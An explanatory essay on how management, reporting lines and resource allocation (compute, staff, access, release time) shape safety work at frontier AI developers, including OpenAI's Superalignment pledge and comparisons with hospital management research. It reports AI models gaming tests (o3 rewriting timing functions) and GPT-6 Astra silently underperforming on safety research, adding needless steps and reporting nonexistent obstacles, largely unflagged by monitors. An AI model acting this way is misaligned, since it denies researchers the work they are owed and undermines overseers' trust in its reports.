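# How management and organisational structure affect safety work in AI companies

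## What do management quality and organisational structure mean in an AI company?

Safety work in an AI company is the technical and governance work meant to keep the company's systems from causing serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Much of it happens inside frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies mostly decide for themselves how many people do safety work, how much compute (computing power, chiefly specialised chips) it gets, and how long they delay a launch for it.

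How well management decisions are carried out depends on the organisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists organisational culture, leadership structure and incentives among the factors that affect how a developer manages risk. It also finds little evidence so far on how well the industry's risk management works in practice.

### From a new model to a release

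A developer builds a model in overlapping stages. Staff first collect and clean training data. In pre-training, they train the model on that data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, until it has general knowledge and skills. In post-training, they refine the model, often by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and they alternate between this and testing until it does what they want. They then connect it to other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters, and deploy it to the public or only to the company's own employees. After that, they monitor its behaviour and keep updating it.

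Technical safety work means research on making models behave as intended, plus the testing, monitoring and safeguards for particular models. It can take place at each of these stages. Staff can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, and during post-training they can teach the model to refuse certain requests. Before a launch, they run evaluations, which measure whether the model has a dangerous skill such as carrying out cyberattacks. They also red-team the model, meaning that people or automated systems attack it to find its weak points. Staff add filters to the finished system and continue monitoring it once people use it.

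Governance work sets and enforces the rules, reviews, reports and decision rights that control how the company builds and releases models, including who runs each test, which results delay a launch and who signs off. Since 2023 several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which state in advance what the company will do if a model proves dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a version of OpenAI's framework under which, if a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must halt further development until specified safeguards are in place. Somebody still has to judge whether a model has reached that level, and whether the risk that remains after the safeguards is acceptable. As of February 2026 there was no established mechanism for checking the second judgement before release. Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally.

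### Four terms

Management quality is how well an organisation sets goals, tracks work, corrects problems and handles staff. It is separate from which goals the organisation picks, so a well-run company can pursue a bad aim efficiently. Meta provides an example of the difference. In June 2026 its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the leadership "did an atrocious job explaining the vision" when it moved staff into a new applied AI division, according to Financial Express' *‘We did an atrocious job’*. He criticised how the move was handled but did not take back the goal, and he thought the move had to be fast.

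Economists who score management quality in surveys define it in much the same way. In *World Management Survey at 18*, Scur, Sadun and colleagues (2021) include monitoring, targets and the handling of staff, but leave out innovation, finance and decisions to open or close operations. They leave open whether strict targets at every step would hurt a firm that designs highly innovative products, or whether good data and sensible incentives would make a research lab more productive. That question matters here because a frontier AI developer is a good deal closer to a research lab than to a car plant.

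Formalisation is the degree to which roles, procedures and decisions are written down and followed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sorted models into safety levels and tied the levels to security and deployment standards that the company had to meet.

Span of control is the number of people who report to one manager. By March 2026, Meta had planned an applied AI engineering team with 50 employees per manager, twice the usual upper limit (Zillman, 2026, *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss*). By June the company was aiming for a maximum of about 20, and in September it was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like to lead teams again (Tronco, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has only one direct report, his chief of staff, and every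 other senior leader reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei (Fore, 2026, *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff*).

A wide span of control removes layers and speeds up communication, but it leaves managers less attention for each person. André Spicer, a professor of organisational behaviour whom Zillman interviewed, expects junior staff to get overlooked in very flat teams while "the loudest people or the problem cases" take up the manager's time. If Spicer is right, a junior tester with a vague worry about a model would be easy to miss in a team of 50. This is an inference from how managers spend their time, not a finding about safety.

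A reporting line is the chain of who answers to whom, and therefore who can overrule whom. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety work an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described the change as part of a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams.

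### "Bureaucratic" and "chaotic"

How much a company writes down is separate from whether its decisions are consistent and carried out. The definition of formalisation covers both ("written down and followed"), but some companies have one without the other. People who complain about a company often place it on a single scale from bureaucratic to chaotic, which is misleading because it combines the two.

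Organisation researchers long ago stopped placing organisations on a single scale. Pugh, Hickson and colleagues (1968) compared the structures of many organisations and found four basic dimensions, including how far an organisation structures its activities and how far it concentrates authority. They concluded that the idea of one "bureaucratic type" was no longer useful. For safety work in AI companies, two dimensions are enough, and they give four combinations.

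| | Decisions are consistent and people carry them out | Decisions keep shifting or nobody carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| **Much in writing** | Working bureaucracy: a written threshold calls for a test, and the launch waits for the result | Paper bureaucracy: the threshold exists, but the launch goes ahead before the test ends |
| **Little in writing** | Reliable informality: no rule exists, but the team lead tests every model and colleagues accept a "no" | Chaos: whether anyone tests a model depends on who is around that week |

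Outsiders cannot tell a company that follows its procedures from one that has them only on paper, because both publish the same documents. Even careful surveys struggle to make this distinction. *The International Empirics of Management* (Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues) calls a practice "structured" when a firm has formalised it and people routinely carry it out in a consistent way, so the definition covers both having a practice and using it. But the paper acknowledges that its questionnaire measures which structures a firm has and misses how much the firm uses them, so a manager can list a dozen performance indicators without having looked at most of them for a year.

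The record on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how little organisational structure and management quality reveal about each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the published frameworks of 12 companies, gave xAI 75% for the part on speaking up, where the company promises to protect whistleblowers. Wayt's *The People Running Elon Musk's xAI* described frequent reorganisations, demotions and firings on the teams building the company's models and products as Musk became more involved. Neither source establishes whether xAI would have protected an employee who raised an alarm.

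### Three explanations for weak safety work

A safety team might get fewer chips than its company promised, or a launch might go ahead before the tests finish. This could happen because the leaders don't want the safety work much, or at all, because they want it but can't afford it, or because they want it and can afford it but the organisation fails to deliver it. Only the last is strictly a problem of management quality.

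*Justifying Non-Compliance* (Corneliussen, 2004) reviews three explanations for why firms break regulations. Two concern what leaders want. The firm may be an "amoral calculator", which breaks a rule when that is cheaper than obeying it, or a "political citizen", which is inclined to obey but may defy a rule it finds unreasonable. The third explanation is organisational failure, where managers misunderstand the rule or lose track of what their staff are doing.

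Each explanation predicts something different. If leaders do not want safety work, it should be neglected in good years as well as bad ones, while the company delivers what its leaders do care about on schedule. The strongest evidence for this would be a record showing that leaders heard the case for the work, had the means to do it and refused. Better managers would not help safety much in such a company, and might only speed up its other work.

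If the company lacks the resources for safety work, its safety spending should fall when funds or chips run short, along with other activities that bring in no revenue, and recover when the shortage ends. By Fore's account, Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026. A company of that size is rarely short of money, and is more likely to be short of chips or worried that a rival will launch first. When its total compute doubles and the safety team's share of it halves, its leaders have made a choice, even if fear of losing the race made them feel they had none. It is therefore hard to separate being unwilling to do safety work from being unable to.

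In an organisational failure, the company clearly decides in favour of safety work and somebody assigns the resources, but the work does not happen and the leaders find out late. Corneliussen cites Christopher Stone's 1975 study of corporate scandals, in which managers often had not heard about their subordinates' shortcuts, and safety-testing engineers lacked the authority to make anyone attend to their concerns. If organisational failure is the cause, the same faults should appear in work that leaders want for commercial reasons, and fixing the management should improve safety even with the same leaders and budget.

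Comparing safety work with product work inside one company is therefore probably the most useful test. The comparison is uneven, though, because a botched product brings complaints and lost revenue within days, while a skipped safety test usually has no visible result. So a mediocre organisation would tend to fail at safety first, even if its leaders were sincere. But leaders who badly want something check whether it happened, and they control how long an organisational failure lasts. If a failure continues for years after they learn of it, it starts to look like their preference.

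A single incident seldom shows which of the three models fits a company. Corneliussen studied a Norwegian biotechnology firm that had to report all accidents to the authorities. When it applied to renew a licence, the firm admitted that at least 8 of its 142 releases that year had been accidental releases of incompletely inactivated genetically modified organisms. It had not reported them, and it blamed "an uncertainty over when the Institute should be informed". That may have been honest confusion or a convenient excuse. Even with access to the regulator's file and interviews with the firm, Corneliussen could not fit the case into any one model. OpenAI's failure to provide the compute it had promised to one of its safety teams is similarly ambiguous unless we know who decided what, and when.

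### What the evidence can bear

Measured outcomes, such as deaths, accidents or errors counted across many organisations, some better managed than others, deserve the most weight. Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues warn that their own correlations between management and business success do not prove a cause, since successful firms may invest more in management. This is a selection effect, a misleading correlation that arises because the organisations that adopt a practice already differed from the rest. Experiments avoid this problem by changing the management of some organisations and leaving others alone. The larger problem is that AI companies have almost no outcome data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it difficult to judge whether current practices reduce risk, or even how consistently companies follow them. Most measured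 outcomes therefore come from other settings, such as hospitals, and we can be less confident that the findings apply to AI companies.

Accident investigators can demand documents and question staff, so they can trace how a warning travelled through an organisation and where it stopped, which a survey cannot do. But each inquiry covers a single organisation that failed. Companies with the same bad habits that avoid an accident through luck are never investigated, so it is hard to tell from an inquiry alone how dangerous the habits were. The record is also incomplete. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whom Corneliussen quotes, lists "critical conversations never recorded" among the gaps.

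Sworn testimony is good evidence of what a witness saw, said or received, because lying carries a legal penalty and opposing lawyers can test the account. It is weaker evidence of motives, because witnesses in a lawsuit often have a side, and a quarrel with a chief executive may affect how someone remembers the whole period. Messages and minutes written at the time are better evidence than later recollections of them.

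Press reports are often the only source of information about an AI company, and they are more reliable about events than about the reasons for them. Even events are sometimes disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). As for reasons, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed a wave of executive departures to strategy, but also quoted an unnamed source who described them as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. A departure is well established when both the company and the person confirm it, but an anonymous explanation for it is weak evidence unless several people with different interests give the same one.

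Ratings of AI companies are the weakest of the five for showing how management affects safety, even though their percentages and rankings make them look the most like measurement. Most of them grade published text. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, which shows that most of the companies had put hardly anything about it into their frameworks. Nvidia got 75%, partly for promising regular safety drills and interviews with its engineers, but the score doesn't show whether the company holds the drills.

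## How does safety work get its computing power, staff and time?

A safety team needs chips to run experiments, people to design those experiments, access to unreleased models, and time in the launch schedule for testing. A different manager usually controls each of these, so a team can get one and still be held up because it lacks another. OpenAI's process is the best known, because people close to it have described it to reporters and the company has published some figures about its research division. Other developers may allocate these resources differently.

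### The compute budget and requests for more

Safety researchers train small models to try out a method, run large models many times to look for failures, and keep other models running as monitors. All of this uses graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that other teams also want for training the next model and serving customers. In 2023 and 2024 OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget that it reassessed every quarter, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. A team that started a new project between budget meetings could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. Senior executives could turn down these requests, and they routinely turned down those from at least one safety team.

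Refusing a safety team's request for compute is not in itself a sign of bad management, since chips are scarce and every team is presumably refused sometimes. It is more worrying if nobody can say how much compute the team is entitled to, or if the team has to make its case again each quarter for an experiment that takes two quarters. The age of the chips also matters, because an old chip does less computation in an hour than a new one, and a budget counted in hours would not show the difference.

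Since early 2026, researchers have also come to depend on coding agents, AI models that write and run code with little supervision. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep these agents. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A manager who limits a safety team's use of agents can therefore slow its work badly without cutting its experiment budget or staff.

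### Hiring

In a large company, a team leader normally needs a senior manager and the finance department to approve a new post. The team then needs recruiters to find candidates and colleagues to interview them. Any of these people can stop or delay a hire, often without intending to hold back safety work. If interviewers are busy with a product launch, an approved post can stay empty for months and still appear as growth in the staffing plan.

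Leaders can also move existing staff into safety work, which is faster than hiring but easier to undo. In 2026, OpenAI put more research effort into safety and alignment (making models behave as intended), partly by hiring and partly by switching existing staff over, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

A company decides how many safety staff to hire and also what experience to look for, which a headcount does not show. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in autumn 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an essay in which Robinson could not recall any colleague in three and a half years who had experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of that criticism correct. Robinson's recollection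 is one person's view of a large company, but someone in that job would have met many of the people doing safety work.

### Access to unreleased models

Safety staff have to test a model before its public release, so they need access to it, preferably to several versions from different points in training. The people who run the training can refuse access, and so can those responsible for security, who have good reasons to limit how many employees can use a powerful model. If access is poorly managed, testers might receive an early version and never learn how the final one differs, or wait a week for permissions while the launch date stays the same.

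Safety can be a reason both to give staff access to a model and to restrict that access, and these aims sometimes conflict. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work for long periods and released to a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught, so the company suspended access. It built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. Staff found the problems by using the model, but by then it was already doing real work.

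Outside testers depend even more on the company's permission. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which is placing six people inside the company for four months. The assessors get selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, along with the tools and compute to run their own tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Unlike an employee, an assessor with a list of agreed materials may have to ask before following up an unexpected lead.

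### Days in the release schedule

Time is the easiest of the three resources for other teams to use up. If training finishes two weeks late and the launch date does not move, the testers lose two weeks. The executive who sets the date can refuse to give them more time, and usually also has customers and investors waiting for the launch.

Some companies have explicitly set aside time for safety work. In November 2026 OpenAI described a process with three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by its own employees, and release to the outside world. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these requirements slow releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI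 Foundation's board may oversee them, so some decisions could be made without either body looking at them.

A required review does not protect time for testing if people can ignore it. Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing OpenAI's safety review, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told them the review was "just kind of completely ignored".

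How much time testers need depends on the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. METR caught the model cheating on tests, in one case by rewriting the timing functions so that its program appeared to run faster. Three weeks was enough to find this, but it would be short for a model that works unattended for days, because each trial would also take days.

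Much longer delays followed in 2026. The Greek trade site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether rivals applied comparable standards. Anthropic says its decision was not a response to any safety incident. Both delays are strong evidence that leaders can stop the schedule when they choose to, but weaker evidence that safety teams benefit, since a team gains from a pause only if it has the staff and chips to use it.

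### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Farrow and Marantz, in an article discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, put the promise's potential value at more than a billion dollars. Leike told them the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

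Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received that compute. It got far less, through the ordinary quarterly budget, and the company routinely refused its requests for flex capacity. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's questions.

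According to The New Yorker's 2026 account, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its real share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

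By then the team had also lost its main advocate, Sutskever. In November 2023 he and other members of OpenAI's board voted to fire Altman, then took him back after the staff rebelled. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. According to Kahn's sources, nobody else on the team had enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute. Five of them supported Leike's public statement that the research had become harder and harder to do over the preceding months, and said access to compute had worsened after the board crisis. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning, before Sutskever took any part in the attempt to remove Altman.

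In mid-May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

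OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising the level of its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They described giving more weight to testing models under development and less to theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI later disputed the New Yorker's report that team members believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money. It has since reorganised its safety staff several times.

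### Who decided, and why

If the sources are right, the leaders knew about the shortfall, because senior executives handled the refusals themselves and Leike complained to one of them directly. A purely organisational failure, with leaders unaware of the problem, therefore doesn't explain the shortfall, though this only partly answers the question of who decided.

The leaders' reasons are harder to establish. Murati's reported remark fits either a company that could not spare the chips or one that had made a promise without working out what it would require. Altman and Brockman's statement suggests another possibility, that the leaders wanted safety work but valued this kind less than tests on the next product. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, rejects the milder explanations. He argues that a company which called its own technology an existential threat should not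 have disbanded the team within a year, whatever it had learned in the meantime. That is a fair criticism of the decision, but Salib infers the leaders' motives largely from the departures of safety researchers, which are better evidence of what the researchers believed.

If the shortage began with the team, as the dissenting source says, the loss of Sutskever cannot have caused it, though it may have made it worse. The explanation would then lie in the original promise or in what the leaders wanted all along. If the shortage began after November 2023, office politics becomes a more likely cause. Five sources against one is some reason to believe that access got worse, but all six spoke anonymously, and people who worked together may have formed a shared version of events. Both accounts could be true if the allocation was bad from the start and then got worse.

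Either way, the arrangement was poor management, because a team's budget should not depend on whether one of its leaders is still on good terms with the chief executive. If the allocation had been in writing, and a named executive had been required to explain any shortfall, it might have survived Sutskever's absence. At the least, someone would have had to admit earlier that the promise was unrealistic.

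### What 20% could mean

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. These options provide very different amounts of compute when a company's total is growing fast.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples this every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700, for a total of 4,000 units over four years. "Secured to date" refers to the first 100 units, so a pledge of a fifth is 20 units. The table compares the possible readings with what many people took the promise to mean, a fifth of all the compute.

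| Reading of the pledge (hypothetical) | Share of year 1 | Share of year 2 | Share of year 3 | Share of year 4 | Share of all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total, 5 each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 units in total, 1 a year and then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

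Under the most generous reading, the team gets 800 units, forty times as much as under the least generous. Salib described the pledge as 20% "of its computing resources", omitting the limit to compute secured to date, and many other readers must have understood it that way. A pledge based on the compute a company already has sounds large when it is made, but it becomes a smaller share of the total every year as the company adds more.

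The same arithmetic makes the reported 1% to 2% hard to interpret. In the first year of the example, that share is 1 or 2 units. This is well short of the 5 units a year that an even spread requires, but it would be on schedule if the company meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. If the company's total had already reached 300 units when the sources made their estimate, the share would be 3 to 6 units, roughly enough for an even spread. So the percentage alone does not prove that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its promise. The stronger evidence is that executives kept refusing requests, that Murati reportedly called the commitment unrealistic, and that the company dissolved the team ten months into a four-year plan.

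OpenAI could still argue that the promise was to the research and that other teams have continued it. The four years end in July 2027. If OpenAI's compute has grown roughly as in the example, alignment work across the company could pass the 20-unit mark without any special effort, so the literal pledge required little. A useful pledge would state either the computing time per quarter on a named generation of chips or a percentage of the company's current total, and say which work counts.

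### Figures for 2025 and 2026

No developer has published enough figures to show what share of its staff, money and compute goes to safety. OpenAI has released the most, and no comparable figures from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI appear to be public, so ranking the companies by safety spending would be guesswork.

The best recent figure on staffing is that the documented workweeks OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. OpenAI says this was the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas, so the percentage doesn't just reflect growth from a tiny base while other areas added more time. But it doesn't show how many workweeks went to safety or what share of all research effort they made up. The figure also covers only documented work, so better record-keeping could account for some of the growth.

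Growth picked up sharply after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident convinced OpenAI that sealed-off computing environments alone could not contain its most capable systems. The company evidently had people it could move to safety work once its leaders thought it urgent, which suggests that any shortage of safety staff before July was at least partly a matter of priorities.

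OpenAI has said that monitoring its models' behaviour can take about 20% as much compute as running them, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the Superalignment pledge. Monitoring is safety work that uses a lot of compute, but this compute grows automatically with use of the models, and none of it goes to research. A company that counted it as safety compute could report a large share even while its alignment researchers were short of compute.

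Figures for safety funding given to outsiders are easier to find than internal budgets. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds independent alignment research. The grant doesn't show how large OpenAI's internal safety budget is, and it is small compared with what the company's own researchers use. One could count every developer's published safety papers, but papers leave out most testing and safeguards, and a company that publishes freely would look better than one that does the same work privately.

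### The price of a team

A safety team's needs include AI use, and OpenAI's figures on its coding agents give a rough idea of the cost. In October 2026 the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day. At that rate, a team of 25, the size of OpenAI's Superalignment team when it ended, would use $13.2 million worth in a year of 220 working days.

This is what an outside customer would pay at list prices. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but chips that serve its researchers cannot serve customers at the same time, so when capacity is short, the list price may fairly measure what the company gives up. The median covers the whole research division, and safety researchers may use more or less. At the 90th percentile, daily use was $23,000 per person. A team of 25 people at that level would use $126.5 million a year.

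Prices also go out of date within weeks. In mid-August OpenAI (2026) put the median at just over $600 a day, which would have made the same team's bill $3.3 million. By September it was $1,500, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In early October Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* put the recent growth at roughly a doubling every month. A safety team with a fixed annual allowance for agents could fall far behind its colleagues before the next budget, even if the allowance was initially generous.

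The $13.2 million for agents leaves out salaries and, more importantly, the compute for training and testing models. The New Yorker roughly valued the Superalignment pledge at a billion dollars over four years, which is $250 million a year, or $10 million for each of 25 people. The agents would cost about a twentieth of that. A company could give its safety researchers unlimited coding help and still give them too few chips for their experiments.

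### Resources are not results

Equal spending on safety and on other research may not buy equal amounts of work. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI first noticed its GPT-6 Astra model behaving oddly when staff used it for safety research. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project to measure how models sabotage work made no progress for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

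*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI used pairs of programming tasks to test whether its models perform differently on safety research. The code in each pair did the same thing, but the names, comments and documentation made one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. OpenAI scored the work against a checklist hidden from the model. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety label and about 16% under the capabilities label. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

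Open refusals explain little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points when the researchers excluded them. It was 4.7 points after they also removed cases where the model's written reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only after they removed every case with even a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model is overcautious about tasks that resemble misuse, such as training another model to evade a monitor. The company found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

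The practical damage for a manager is similar whatever the cause. If the test gap carried over fully to daily work, a safety team's $13.2 million of AI use would produce what another team gets for $8.25 million. That is an upper-end illustration, because the experiment covered one kind of coding task. Thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that, in records of employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed an explicit decision to hold back silently in only 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, against 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rate may well be higher, since most of the gap in the experiment appeared without any such decision in Astra's reasoning.

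The automatic monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misaligned behaviour. OpenAI found the problem because several researchers complained that the model was slowing them down. If they had assumed that their projects were just difficult, nothing would have looked wrong, because the budget would still have shown that the safety team had plenty of compute. Researchers might also have abandoned good methods, thinking the methods themselves had failed.

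Agents are also better at some safety tasks than others, even when they try. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that they succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but in only 29% at building the environments in which researchers train and evaluate models. OpenAI's safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind their contributions to its latest models, so spending money on agents does more to speed up the testing of ideas than to produce new ones.

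Robinson goes further and thinks that alignment is a problem of science rather than engineering, and that it is not mainly short of resources. "We don't know how," he said on The Ezra Klein Show. Leike complained in 2024 that his team could not get the chips to do its research. Both can be right, since a field may lack the crucial idea and also lack the compute to test the ideas it has. But if Robinson is right, doubling a safety team's budget could leave the central problem unsolved, and the company would need to give its researchers more time before it trains the next model.

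## Do better-managed organisations have fewer accidents?

Better-managed hospitals and factories tend to have fewer deaths and injuries. Fewer heart-attack patients die in well-managed hospitals, and in the largest experiment, an inexpensive effort to get managers and workers to cooperate cut accidents by 15%. But the evidence is better for a few specific practices than for "good management" as a whole, and nearly all of it concerns harms that happen often enough to count.

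### How economists score management

Researchers usually measure management quality with the World Management Survey. It began in 2004 with 732 manufacturing firms in four countries and has since covered more than 20,000 organisations, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Healthcare*. An interviewer telephones a manager and talks for at least 45 minutes about how the organisation runs day to day. Scur and colleagues explain that the manager should be senior enough to make decisions but not so senior that they have lost touch with daily work. In a hospital, this is usually the nurse who manages a department.

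Interviewers ask open questions, because a closed one such as "Do you track performance?" invites a yes. They might ask how the manager knows whether the department is doing well, and then ask for details. They score each practice from 1 (little or no structure) to 5 (best practice). The 18 practices for factories and 21 for hospitals cover daily operations, monitoring, targets and staff management.

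To combine the scores, researchers calculate how many standard deviations an organisation is above or below the average on each practice. A standard deviation measures how widely a group's scores spread around their average. Suppose hospitals average 2.5 on one practice, with a standard deviation of 0.75. A hospital that scores 4 is two standard deviations above average on that practice. Researchers average these results over all the practices to get an overall score, which they convert to standard deviations in the same way. If the overall scores follow a bell curve, a hospital one standard deviation above average is better managed than about 84% of hospitals.

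Several precautions reduce bias. Managers don't know which answers score highly, and interviewers usually know nothing about the organisation in advance, so a famous hospital doesn't score higher because of its reputation. A supervisor listens to many of the calls and scores them separately, which shows whether an interviewer is too generous. Interviewers also call organisations in more than one country, so that they judge each country by the same standard. Each interview costs $300 to $500. Between 40% and 50% of the organisations agree to take part, and the badly run ones may be more likely to refuse.

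The survey measures general management and mostly leaves out safety procedures. The version for schools, for instance, does not cover how they manage safety. The survey also does not score the conduct of chief executives, which other researchers study separately. Organisations that do well on one practice tend to do well on the others, which makes the average score meaningful but makes it hard to find out which practice produces the benefits.

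### Heart attacks in England and America

Bloom, Propper and colleagues applied the method to English public hospitals in *The impact of competition on management quality* (2015). Hospitals with higher management scores had stronger finances and lost fewer of their heart attack patients. Heart attacks are a good test because ambulances usually take patients to the nearest hospital, so a hospital can't improve its figures by choosing healthier people.

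That link alone doesn't show that better management saved lives. A hospital in a prosperous town may find it easier to recruit both good managers and good doctors, and its patients may be fitter. So the economists studied competition from nearby hospitals, which might push a hospital to improve its management. They couldn't just compare areas with many hospitals to areas with few, because such areas differ in other ways, including how ill people are.

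They got round this by using differences in how closely contested parliamentary seats were. The government controls which English public hospitals open and close, and closing one loses votes, which matters most to a governing party in a marginal constituency, a seat that could go either way. Governments therefore rarely closed hospitals in marginal areas, which kept more of them for reasons that had little to do with medicine. Economists call a factor like this an instrumental variable. Whether a seat is marginal affects the number of hospitals, and should affect how well they are managed and how many patients die only through that number. The assumption would fail if governments also favoured marginal areas in other ways, such as giving their hospitals extra help. The economists checked for hidden policies of this sort, and their results held.

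One additional rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and cut deaths from emergency heart attacks by 9.7%. The published abstract describes the 9.7% as a rise in survival rates, which would be a much larger effect. If 150 of every 1,000 patients die, a 9.7% fall in deaths saves about 15 of them, while a 9.7% rise in survival would save about 82. In their 2010 draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated a management gain of a third of a standard deviation and 10.7% fewer deaths.

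The political accident isolates only the effect of competition, and a hospital with a rival might hire more doctors or buy better equipment as well as improve its management. If better management caused the whole fall in deaths, raising management quality by one standard deviation would reduce deaths by about 24% (9.7 divided by 0.4), which is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

American hospitals show a similar pattern. McConnell, Lindrooth and colleagues, in *Management practices and the quality of care in cardiac units* (2013), scored 18 management practices in 597 heart units, just over half of those in US hospitals that had the right kind of heart laboratory and discharged at least 25 heart-attack patients a year. Better-managed units had fewer deaths within 30 days, after adjustment for patients' risk, and did better on all six measures of whether patients received proper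 care, but they did not have fewer readmissions. The researchers had no natural experiment like the English one, so they could not tell whether management caused the difference.

The six care measures do suggest how management could save lives. Doctors already know much of what a heart-attack patient needs, and a well-run unit is more likely to provide it every time. Most hospitals also had room to improve, since fewer than one in five scored 4 or 5 on more than half of the practices.

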